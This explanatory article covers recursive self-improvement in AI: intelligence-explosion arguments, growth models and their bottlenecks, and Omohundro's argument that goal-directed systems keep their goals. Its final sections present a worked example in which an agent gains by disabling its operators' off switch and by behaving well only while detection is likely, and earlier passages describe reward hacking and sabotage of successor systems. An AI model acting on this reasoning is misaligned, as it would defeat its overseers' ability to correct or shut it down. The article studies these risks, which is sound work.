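# Unexpected outcomes of self-improving AI that starts from modest intelligence

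## Self-improving systems and the surprises expected of them

A self-improving AI system is a program that changes part of itself, or helps build its successor, and works better afterwards. When the change also makes the program better at finding the next change, the gains can build on one another, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A program far weaker than its makers might in principle improve a great deal this way. Its makers could wrongly predict the result in several ways. The program may gain ability much faster than they planned for, or stop improving after a few steps. It may end up serving a goal they never meant to give it, or they may no longer be able to predict what the next version will do.

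### Good's argument and the seed AI

The classic argument comes from I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that people would never have to invent anything else after such a machine, on the condition that it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Later quotations often omit this condition, though Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it.

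An intelligence explosion follows only if each gain in a machine's ability produces a large enough gain in the machine it designs next. The philosopher David Chalmers called this condition the proportionality thesis. I. J. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated whether the condition holds as the open question behind the whole debate. If the returns shrink quickly enough at each step, machines could keep designing better successors forever and their ability would still level off at an unremarkable level.

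Good's chain also begins with a machine that is already above the human level. The usual term for a weaker machine that might reach that level by improving itself is "seed AI". In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that he had invented the term. He defined a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself again. He expected this to continue until the AI hit the limits of the available hardware or became clever enough to build new infrastructure quickly, by which he meant nanotechnology.

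LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on a forum that Yudkowsky founded, presents the popular version of the idea, in which a program would probably begin with "a minimal intelligence" and improve over many iterations to human-level reasoning or beyond. Yudkowsky was more cautious. He argued that self-improvement yields little until the AI has some general intelligence to apply to it, which means that people must first build a fair amount of intelligence. He compared a very weak seed AI to an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. A compiler applies a fixed set of routines wherever they fit and then can make no further improvements. He thought human programmers would do nearly all of the improving in the early stages, while the AI worked on small parts of itself against simple measures of success that the programmers had supplied.

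### What a system can change

How far a system can climb depends partly on which of its parts it can reach. Most current self-improving systems are agents: programs that pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. At the centre of an agent sits a foundation model, a large trained model (usually a language model) on which people build other systems. Around it runs a scaffold, which some authors call a harness: the program that supplies the model's prompts, tools and workflow. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and Σ for the scaffold. Older systems had neither, and some proposals reach below both. Across the whole range, a system might change:

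- its rules, meaning explicit instructions that a person can read, such as a rule of thumb about which cases to examine first;
- its scaffold, including stored notes, tools and the code that decides what the model does next. Such changes are quick and easy to undo, and the foundation model can stay "frozen", with its weights unchanged;
- its weights, through further training, often on material that the system itself produced. This is slower and costs more, but the effects spread across everything the model does;
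- its training method, the algorithm that turns data into weights. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists early examples of AI at work here, among them the discovery of better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks;
- its hardware, usually the slowest part to change, since new chips need factories.

A "modest" starting point can mean very different things. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, began with random moves, but it also had the exact rules of the game and a powerful learning method, neither of which it could alter. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980, started from rules of thumb that he had written by hand. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 started as a simple coding agent built around a foundation model that had already learned from an enormous quantity of text and code. Testing Yudkowsky's claim about the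 need for prior intelligence therefore requires identifying where each system got its ability.

### When improvement becomes recursive

A self-improving system can make task-level improvements, which make it better at its assigned tasks, and meta-level improvements, which make it better at finding further improvements. Suppose an agent fixes bugs in other people's programs and can also edit its own scaffold. If it adds a rule that it must run a program's tests before submitting a fix, and it then fixes more bugs, that is a task-level improvement. Suppose it also starts sorting its past failures by cause and working on the most common cause first. This is a meta-level improvement because it doesn't fix any bugs directly but makes the agent's later edits address real weaknesses more often. The two kinds can overlap because an agent's scaffold is itself code, so an agent that gets better at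 repairing code may also get better at repairing itself. Several recent systems depend on this.

A November 2026 survey builds its definition on the same distinction. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, describe one round of improvement as

$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)};\ \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

Here *X* is the part that changes at version *k*, Φ is the feedback on how well things went, and *I* is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In ordinary self-improvement, *X* changes from version to version while *I* stays the same, so a stronger agent is poor evidence of a stronger improver. The process becomes recursive when *I* also changes and later versions use the revised *I*.

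Two experiments that Liu and colleagues review tested the improver directly. One used MetaRSI-v1, a system that retains and revises the policies governing its own updates. From the same starting system and with matched budgets, a run with a revised improver gained 7.2 points in its second round, against 4.9 for a run without the revision. Over five rounds the totals were 26.2 and 20.7. The other experiment used AIDE², in which a fixed outer program repeatedly rewrites an inner research agent. The inner agent got better at research, so the experimenters tried an improved version in place of the outer program. The two had three runs each and ended with scores of about 0.780 and 0.782, which is no detectable difference. The MetaRSI result is more encouraging, but the gains per round shrank with either improver, and the budgets didn't include the resources used to revise the improver.

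Other authors define self-improvement differently. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" very broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all the work, where the AI builds an entirely new system, or where the gains quickly fizzle out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can involve a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, with no single program that rewrites itself. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a Google DeepMind paper, Peter Sunehag (2026) sets a much stricter requirement. Every system in the sequence must help to build one that is more efficient at improving, so that the next gain of similar size takes less work, or the same resources produce a bigger gain. The AI companies of 2026 that use AI to build its successors easily meet Ord's definition. Whether they meet Sunehag's is an empirical question that faster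 progress alone would not settle, because more computers and contributors can speed up progress even while each comparable improvement takes more work than the last.

In all these definitions, a system's gains make it better at producing its next gains. Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) and found that nearly all studied what they call bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed, external test. Few studied open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also modifies the criteria or machinery of improvement. They add that AI companies publish only some of their work, so the survey may have missed the most advanced research.

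### Scores and what they stand for

A fixed test matters because a system needs some way to tell which of its versions are better in order to keep them. The test is often a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is one kind of proxy objective, a measurable quantity that selection or training pushes upwards as a stand-in for what the makers want. For the bug-repairing agent, the makers want a program that works, and the proxy might be the share of tests that a repaired program passes.

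The agent could raise its test score without fixing the bug, by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. This is reward hacking, which means raising a proxy objective without achieving what it was meant to measure. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because blind trial and error can find the trick if it scores well. In a self-improving system the damage can also spread, because the system keeps the version that cheated and builds the next one from it.

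How easily this happens depends on how the system's work is judged. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's unaided opinion of its own work, the weakest. They observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the signal is stronger. Self-training works where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and code, and degrades where they can't, and models that grade themselves learn to exploit their own grading. A board game is near the safe end of this range because winning under the rules is exactly what the makers want, but most other work has no such reliable test.

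### Four kinds of surprise

An outcome is unexpected only relative to somebody's forecast. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team brought to a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942. The team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off. An onlooker who saw only a chart of the counts would have expected the next pull to do the same. Fermi, who had calculated when the pile would become self-sustaining, ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. Yudkowsky worries that nobody understands thinking machines as well as Fermi understood neutrons, though he does not claim that AI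 behaves like uranium.

To judge whether a self-improving system's result was a surprise, one must first establish what its makers or informed observers expected. Often nobody wrote down a forecast, and a result that looks obvious afterwards may not have been obvious at the time. Four kinds of surprise are worth checking for: how fast the system improves, what goals it serves, how far anyone can still predict it, and whether it stalls or decays.

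On pace, informed people have held flatly opposed expectations. Yudkowsky set out three. In a "fizzle", each further gain in performance costs exponentially more computing, so the gains from reinvestment soon dwindle. In a "combustion", AI takes over a growing share of the world's intellectual work and economic growth gradually speeds up. In an "explosion", one system reinvests its gains in its own software and hardware on short timescales and pulls away from everyone else. His own earlier forecast, from December 2008, was blunter. As *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises it, a process turned on itself should either flatline or take off, and anything resembling human-scale progress is extremely unlikely. That is an unusually testable claim, and a long run of steady, middling gains would count against it. (The formulas behind these expectations belong to the theory of growth.)

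Surprises about goals can arise through reward hacking, where the system pursues a high score instead of what the score was meant to measure, or through goal drift, where what the system in effect pursues or refuses to do changes over successive versions. Liu and colleagues describe tests in which drift occurred without hostile input, when updates that helped with the task at hand led to unsafe behaviour in later tasks. Ord raises the possibility of deliberate sabotage, in which a single AI with the wrong goals corrupts every system that comes after it. There is a separate theory about whether a system that can rewrite itself would try to protect its existing goals.

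Good expected the process to become unpredictable early on. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Researchers closer to the work have the same difficulty. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, conducted in August and September 2025, at AI companies, universities and elsewhere. They largely agreed on what would happen until AI systems can develop AI autonomously. Their predictions diverged after that point, so almost any later outcome would probably surprise some of them. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth, and one company researcher called the point "an event horizon" that he could not see past.

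Stalling and decay get less attention than runaway growth, though a maker who expects an explosion should find them just as surprising. A system stalls when it runs out of changes it can find and recognise as improvements, like the compiler with no routines left to try. It decays when later versions are worse than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues list several forms of decay, including model collapse, where a model deteriorates after training on its own outputs, and loops where a system keeps confirming its own mistakes. In such a loop, the system's internal scores can keep rising while its real ability falls, so its makers may not discover the decline until they test it against something outside the loop.

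## How fast a self-improving system could grow

Yudkowsky's three forecasts (fizzle, combustion and explosion) differ in how much further a system improves when it uses its gains to do more research. A simple model from the economics of innovation reduces this difference to a single number.

### The growth model

Let *S* be the capability of a system's software and *R* the total research done on it so far, in units that make both equal to 1 at the start. Assume that capability is a power of cumulative research:

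$$S = R^{\,r}$$

The returns exponent *r* is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research doubles once. Doubling the research quadruples capability if *r* is 2, but raises it by only about 41% if *r* is 0.5.

For most technologies, people supply the research. Here the software does it, and a system that is twice as capable works twice as fast:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = cS = cR^{\,r}$$

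The constant *c* sets the overall pace. Only the software changes in this model. The hardware stays fixed, and people contribute nothing after the start.

Doubling *S* means multiplying *R* by 2^(1/r), so each doubling of capability needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. But the system now doing that research works at twice the earlier speed. If *T*ₙ is the time that the *n*th doubling takes, then

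$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

When *r* is below 1, this ratio is above 1 and each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. When *r* is above 1, the doublings get quicker. Suppose that the first one takes six months:

| *r* | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 87 months | 321 months |
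| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 0.75 months | 26 months |

Ten doublings make a system about a thousand times as capable. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and the thousandfold gain takes nearly 27 years. Growth never stops, but it falls further and further behind an exponential curve. At *r* = 1, growth is exponential and the same gain takes five years. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last. The doubling times then have a finite sum, 6 ÷ (1 − 0.794), so any number of doublings fits within about 29 months of the start.

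At that point the equation gives an infinite capability, which is impossible. Well before then, the thirtieth doubling would have to take little more than five hours, leaving no time to train or test a new system. The error is to assume that a power law that held over a limited range will hold forever. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) cites a 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth along this kind of curve and reached an infinite population by 2026. Population grew very fast for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. An exponent above 1 is therefore a reason to expect growth to speed up while the same conditions last, but the model alone does not show how long they will last.

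One remedy is to let *r* fall. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use the same basic model for a world in which AI has taken over all AI research. They assume that software has a ceiling, since no program running on a pocket calculator could match a top human expert, and they subtract a fixed amount from *r* at each doubling so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is 40 doublings away, values near the middle of their assumptions, *r* drops below 1 after the seventh doubling. Progress speeds up until the system is about a hundred times as capable as at the start, then slows down.

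### What a modest start changes

The ratio between one doubling time and the next doesn't depend on how capable the system is. A weaker system with the same *r* and *c* starts further back on the same curve. With *r* = 1.5 again, a system that starts ten doublings lower, at about a thousandth of the capability, takes about five years to double for the first time. It needs 22 years to reach the point where the earlier example began. From there it follows the same path and completes all the remaining doublings within 29 months.

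Someone who watched this system for nine years would have seen it double twice, and would probably have concluded that self-improvement has little effect. A fast start can also mislead. At *r* = 0.7, the same weak system completes its first doubling in about nine days and its first ten doublings in a little over 16 months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the growth looks like an explosion. Whether doublings are getting longer or shorter is a better guide than the current pace, but it takes several of them to tell.

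Human work makes the early trend even harder to read. If people add a constant amount of research *H*, total progress becomes *c*(*S* + *H*), and while *S* is much smaller than *H*, almost all of it comes from people. The system's contribution may already be compounding, but it is too small to show in the total.

A modest start could prevent growth altogether if self-improvement requires a minimum ability. A system below that threshold couldn't find a change that improves it, or couldn't recognise one when it did. Its own research would then add nothing, whatever the value of *r*, and it would stay at the same level until people raised it above the threshold. Yudkowsky expected something like this of a seed AI, and some weak language models have got worse when set to improve their own scaffolds.

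### Work that does not speed up

The model assumes that a better system speeds up all of the research. In practice some tasks may not get any faster, and those tasks come to dominate. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives the overall speed-up when a share *p* of the work goes *s* times faster:

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour research project go 50 times faster, those hours shrink to 1.8. The other 10 hours are unchanged, so the project takes 11.8 hours, an overall speed-up of about 8.5 times. Making the AI ten times faster again would raise the overall speed-up only to 9.8, and even an infinitely fast AI could not raise it above 10. Extending the 50-fold speed-up from 90% of the work to 99% would help far more, giving an overall speed-up of about 34.

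If a fixed share of the research never speeds up, *R* eventually accumulates at a constant rate, no matter how capable the system becomes. Capability then grows roughly as time to the power *r*, which is slower than exponential for any *r*. Growth can keep accelerating only if the share that doesn't speed up keeps shrinking.

Nathan Lambert, who works on training language models, applies Amdahl's law to AI research in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects. A researcher gains a great deal from running three or four AI agents at once. Some people can get still more from 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. Lambert expects AI systems to hit the same limit. Agents also tend to propose the same solutions because they are so similar. He thinks the final bottleneck will be the intuition of a few top researchers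 and the time needed to run experiments.

One of the main disputes in the field is whether a shortage of computing power, or "compute", for experiments would stop an intelligence explosion. Copying an AI researcher is easy, but the copies must share the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of models.

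How much this matters depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. If the two are strict complements, like a driver and a lorry, extra thinking adds nothing once the chips are busy. Davidson and Houlden instead assume that research output is labour to the power α times compute to the power 1 − α, so extra labour always helps a little. With α at 0.5, a hundred times as much labour on the same chips gives ten times the output. They apply this to AI that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times faster. The extra copies make progress only 2.8 times faster, because parallel workers get in one another's way, while the faster thinking makes it 5.5 times faster. Together, these changes provide 900 times the labour but make progress only about 15 times faster.

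Surveys give figures of a similar size. Davidson and Houlden cite five AI researchers whose answers implied that software progress would go about 10 times faster, or 28 times faster when they were asked about each source of the speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden themselves settle on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. All these figures come from judgement or from an assumed formula. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to use spending data to measure how well labour can substitute for compute was inconclusive. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff or twice the chips.

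Limited compute also slows a system that does keep accelerating. With Davidson and Houlden's typical values for the effects of fixed compute and crowding among parallel workers, the threshold stays at *r* = 1, but doubling times change much more gradually. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last instead of 21%. If the first doubling takes six months, the limit comes about 90 months after the start instead of 29.

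A shortage of compute could also limit growth because some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once there is too little training compute to make use of them, and capability stays the same until someone builds more. They cite evidence that past algorithmic progress helped more at large scales. But they add that researchers may have developed such algorithms because compute was growing, and might have looked for others if it had not been.

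### Delays and harder problems

A new version also has to be built and tested before it can help with the next one. Suppose this takes at least three months. In the *r* = 1.5 example, the first four doublings take 6, 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months, and each later doubling takes 3. Growth becomes exponential and never reaches infinity, and the thousandfold gain takes about 35 months instead of 26.

Fermi's reactor shows how much a delay can slow growth. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, just enough for the reaction to grow. About 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, as fission products decayed, and the reaction could not grow without them, so the number of neutrons took two minutes to double. Yudkowsky notes that with the same multiplication, but with all the neutrons released immediately, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

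Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds delay into a model of a whole research organisation, people included. He defines a "recursive reproduction number", much like the number that epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects:

$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here *a* is the gain in later research productivity that an improvement in the AI could bring, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, integration and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If the resulting number is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effects die away. In the simple growth model, with no delay and no losses, this number equals *r*.

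The delay before an improvement feeds back into research doesn't move the threshold, but it limits how fast the improvement can multiply. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the extra capability can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 per cycle, or 2.25 a year, however much research the organisation does in that time. Growth would be even slower in an organisation that has only just crossed the threshold, and Burtsev thinks it would be hard to tell from ordinary progress. In his model, spending more on research speeds everything up but doesn't move the organisation across the threshold.

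Increasing difficulty can also end a period of acceleration. Burtsev gives each research paradigm a frontier, and σ rises without limit as capability approaches it. In one of his scenarios, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 as AI takes a larger part in research, and then drops back. Without any feedback, the system reaches arbitrary marks for human-level AI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With the mild feedback in this scenario, it takes about 13 and 25 years. In his most extreme scenario, it takes 4.5 and just under 5. Burtsev chose these values to illustrate the mechanism and says that no data yet determine them.

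Physical limits can keep software progress from reaching users. Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times the computing capacity of human-level AI. If human-level AI arrives when there is eight times the capacity it needs, construction of new capacity stays ahead of the software's needs. If there is only twice the capacity it needs, a shortage develops before superintelligence is reached and delays it.

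### Where current estimates fall

Davidson and Houlden estimate *r* by starting from a measurement and adjusting it. In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also makes more capable models possible, and then to about 4 to allow for later improvements such as better prompts and scaffolds. Then they lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have the easy discoveries that came with each increase in hardware scale. Finally, they lower it to a median of 1.2 to account for software research becoming more like other fields as it matures.

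They put the plausible range at 0.4 to 3.6 and give about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. They also give a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years' progress in under a year, and a 20% chance that it would make more than ten. These forecasts apply only after AI can do all AI research, and assume that nobody pauses the process for safety checks or legal review. The estimate is very uncertain because some of the adjustments double or nearly halve it, and only the starting figure of 1.4 measures the return to research directly.

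Cunningham and colleagues test whether the feedback is already strong enough today. They look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capability grows ever faster with no increase in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. Their condition is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term compares the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *g*_A, with that of research effort, *g*_R. The other two are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The elasticity ε_{R,C} measures how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and ε_{C,A} measures how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. In the simple growth model, both elasticities equal 1, so the condition becomes *r* > 1.

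Their data suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the first term is about 1. They measure capability with an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to it. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double the amount of effective research, which is roughly 15% more per point. The actual increase since early 2025 appears to be about 9% per point, even if one accepts a company survey in which engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, so the loop is at most a little over half as strong as it would need to be.

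This conclusion is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and the 9% figure would exceed it. But if the true productivity gain were twofold, the figure would be only about 4% per point, below either threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

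Crossing the threshold might also produce only a "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total would only halve. The spurt then ends unless AI learns to improve the other process. Some improvements are also inherently limited. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double its speed.

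### The case for a fast rise and the case against

Yudkowsky begins his argument for an explosion with evolution, which made human ancestors much more intelligent without needing exponentially more time for each step. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits this is a great simplification. He then argues that people have built up agriculture, science and computing without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite how they think. An AI could put its gains into all three, so its growth should be steeper than anything in human history. It could also begin by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing access to more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

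In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treats the rate of improvement as the effort applied to a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, each gain increases the effort available for the next. Thorstad reports that in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In the simple growth model, those times correspond to an *r* of about 4.5, above the top of Davidson and Houlden's range.

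The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for a more gradual rise, and he debated the question with Yudkowsky in writing from late 2008 and in person in 2011. Yudkowsky has summarised the opposing view, though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. On this view, the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, although it is full of intelligent people who constantly reinvest what they discover, so replacing some of them with machines gives no reason to expect a different kind of curve. One AI would also be tiny beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so most improvements to AI would come from outside it. An economist writing at Econlib also expects any superintelligence to arrive gradually and in many places, with no decisive advantage for whoever develops it first.

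Gradual growth in this sense could still be very fast, since Hanson has predicted that an economy run by machines would take between a month and a year to double in size. Burtsev's model also suggests that the number of contributors does not determine the speed of growth. If improvements pass easily between organisations, the whole group can be above the threshold even when every member is below it. For example, three laboratories that each have a reproduction number of 0.6 alone, and each gain 0.25 from each of the other two, reach 1.1 together. In one of Burtsev's illustrative comparisons, an open network of this type moved from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while closed laboratories with stronger internal feedback took 6.1 years. Growth could therefore be explosive even if Hanson is right that no single AI would pull away from the rest.

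Thorstad calls sustained growth of the kind Bostrom describes an extraordinary claim, and argues that its supporters have not produced the strong evidence it needs. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take 20 years. He also argues that ideas get harder to find. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving on schedule between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry made up for an 18-fold fall in research productivity with far more labour and capital.

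The growth model already allows for ideas getting harder to find. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling needs 59% more research than the one before, so research productivity falls the whole time. Progress still speeds up because each doubling makes the researcher twice as fast. It would slow only if difficulty rose faster than ability, and the chip example supports the opposite conclusion from the one Thorstad intends. Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. That is a return of about 5 by the measure Cunningham and colleagues use. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, with their output rising in step with the transistor count, growth would have exploded.

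That last condition assumes a lot, and Thorstad has a stronger objection to it. Some defenders of the singularity treat hardware gains as gains in intelligence, which leads to the claim that AI became 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. Thorstad asks what "intelligence" could mean if that were true. A thousandfold rise in efficiency may speed up a system's research by much less than a thousandfold, and a high return on efficiency would then matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate the effect of capability on research separately, although they consider it the hardest part of their condition to measure.

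Lambert accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but he expects so much friction that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Besides the limits on parallel work, he points to competition for money and chips inside companies, where people will still decide which projects get them. He also thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best human researchers balance many aims and make several ideas work together. He compares the current excitement with that around AutoML, techniques for automatically finding better model designs, which never changed his work as a doctoral student.

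Some of Lambert's evidence has dated quickly. He wrote that it would be "nearly impossible" to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. In September 2026, as Sunehag recounts, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents for 88 hours to prove that a form of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages. The result shows that AI systems can coordinate on a much larger scale than Lambert expected, but not that 10,000 agents could design a better language model, because mathematics suits this approach in that a computer can check a proof. His straight line also depends on what is measured, since steady point gains on Epoch AI's index require exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency or compute.

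Lambert's point about narrow research has held up better. Cunningham and colleagues also think that AI's progress could accelerate on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making algorithms more efficient, while staying slow on everything else. Lambert doubts that this kind of work will lead to the new paradigms that AI needs, such as models that keep learning after their release. In Burtsev's model, a new paradigm moves the frontier outward and allows another period of acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues leave open the possibility that narrow work could produce a new paradigm by accident. A system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help it with many other kinds of work.

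## Whether a system that rewrites itself keeps its goals and stays predictable

The growth models treat capability as a single quantity and don't address what a system would use it for. A system that can rewrite its own code might also rewrite its own goal, on purpose or by accident. I. J. Good thought that nobody could guess what principles the later machines would devise. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in 2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued nearly the opposite: almost any sufficiently advanced system would try to keep its goal unchanged, and some of its behaviour would follow from this.

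### Why an agent would keep its goal

In this argument, a utility function represents the agent's goal by giving every possible outcome a number according to how well it serves that goal. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Changing the goal is also an action, so the agent judges the change by its current goal.

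Suppose that a program's utility is the number of chess games it wins. It expects to play 1,000 more games and win 90% of them. It could instead change its goal to winning at draughts, in which case it would win about 950 games of draughts and only 10 of chess:

$$E[\text{chess wins} \mid \text{keep the goal}] = 0.9 \times 1000 = 900$$

$$E[\text{chess wins} \mid \text{change the goal}] = 10$$

The program keeps its goal because it makes the choice before the change, when it counts only chess wins, even though the changed program would rate its 950 wins highly.

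The same reasoning favours changes that don't affect the goal, such as a faster search for good moves. In a short talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said such a system would study itself closely before changing anything, because a subtle error in its goal could spoil everything it did afterwards.

Even a careful agent would accept some risk, though. Suppose a rewrite would raise the chess program's expected wins from 900 to 1,000, but might contain a bug that changes its goal and leaves it winning none. The rewrite is worth making if the chance of the bug is below 10%. Now suppose the program makes ten such rewrites, each with the same proportional gain and a 5% risk. Each rewrite is worth making by the program's original goal, but that goal has only about a 60% chance of surviving all ten.

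### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. Several follow from the chess example. If there is a 20% chance that the operators will switch the program off before its first game, its expected wins fall from 900 to 720, so a safe way to disable the switch would add 180 expected wins. A second computer that lets it play twice as many games would add 900. The program can reach these conclusions without fearing death or loving property, and they would be much the same if its goal were to prove theorems or earn money.

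In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) grouped the instrumental goals he expected into four drives: using resources more efficiently, self-preservation, acquiring more resources, and finding new ways to serve the goal. Self-preservation includes protecting the utility function, perhaps by keeping several locked copies of it. He doubted that barriers to self-modification would hold for long, because a system that could not edit its own code might write a separate program to do the forbidden work.

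By "drive", Omohundro meant a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it. The risk of being caught can counteract it. If tampering with the off switch carried a 30% chance that the operators would notice and delete the program, tampering would give it 630 expected wins, fewer than the 720 it could expect by leaving the switch alone. A weak system would often be in this position because its attempts would probably fail. Its good behaviour would then be little evidence of how a more capable version with the same goal would behave.

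### Agents that change their goals

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to his argument. A utility function might refer to itself, for example by rewarding the agent for storing a zero in place of its utility function. A utility function might also take up so much storage that the agent would benefit from deleting rarely used parts. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman and found more interesting, involves an agent in a conflict. The agent could add a desire for revenge to its goal, even revenge that would harm itself, and reveal this to its opponent as a deterrent. It would then be serving its present goal by adopting a different one, so competition between AI systems could give them goals that their makers had not chosen.

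More serious exceptions appear when one asks how an agent evaluates its future. An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), proved that an agent would leave its utility function alone if it modified itself only for a strict gain. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, extended the result to agents that may also make changes they regard as neutral. They called such an agent "realistic". In simplified notation, it values an action *a*, after a history *h*, as

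$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u + \gamma V^{\pi'}\right]$$

Here *u* is the utility of what happens next, and *V* is the value of everything after that, both measured by the agent's present utility function. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later events less weight. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and π′ is the agent's policy after the action takes effect. If the first version chooses its actions perfectly by this formula, every later version will serve the original goal just as well, even if the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time.

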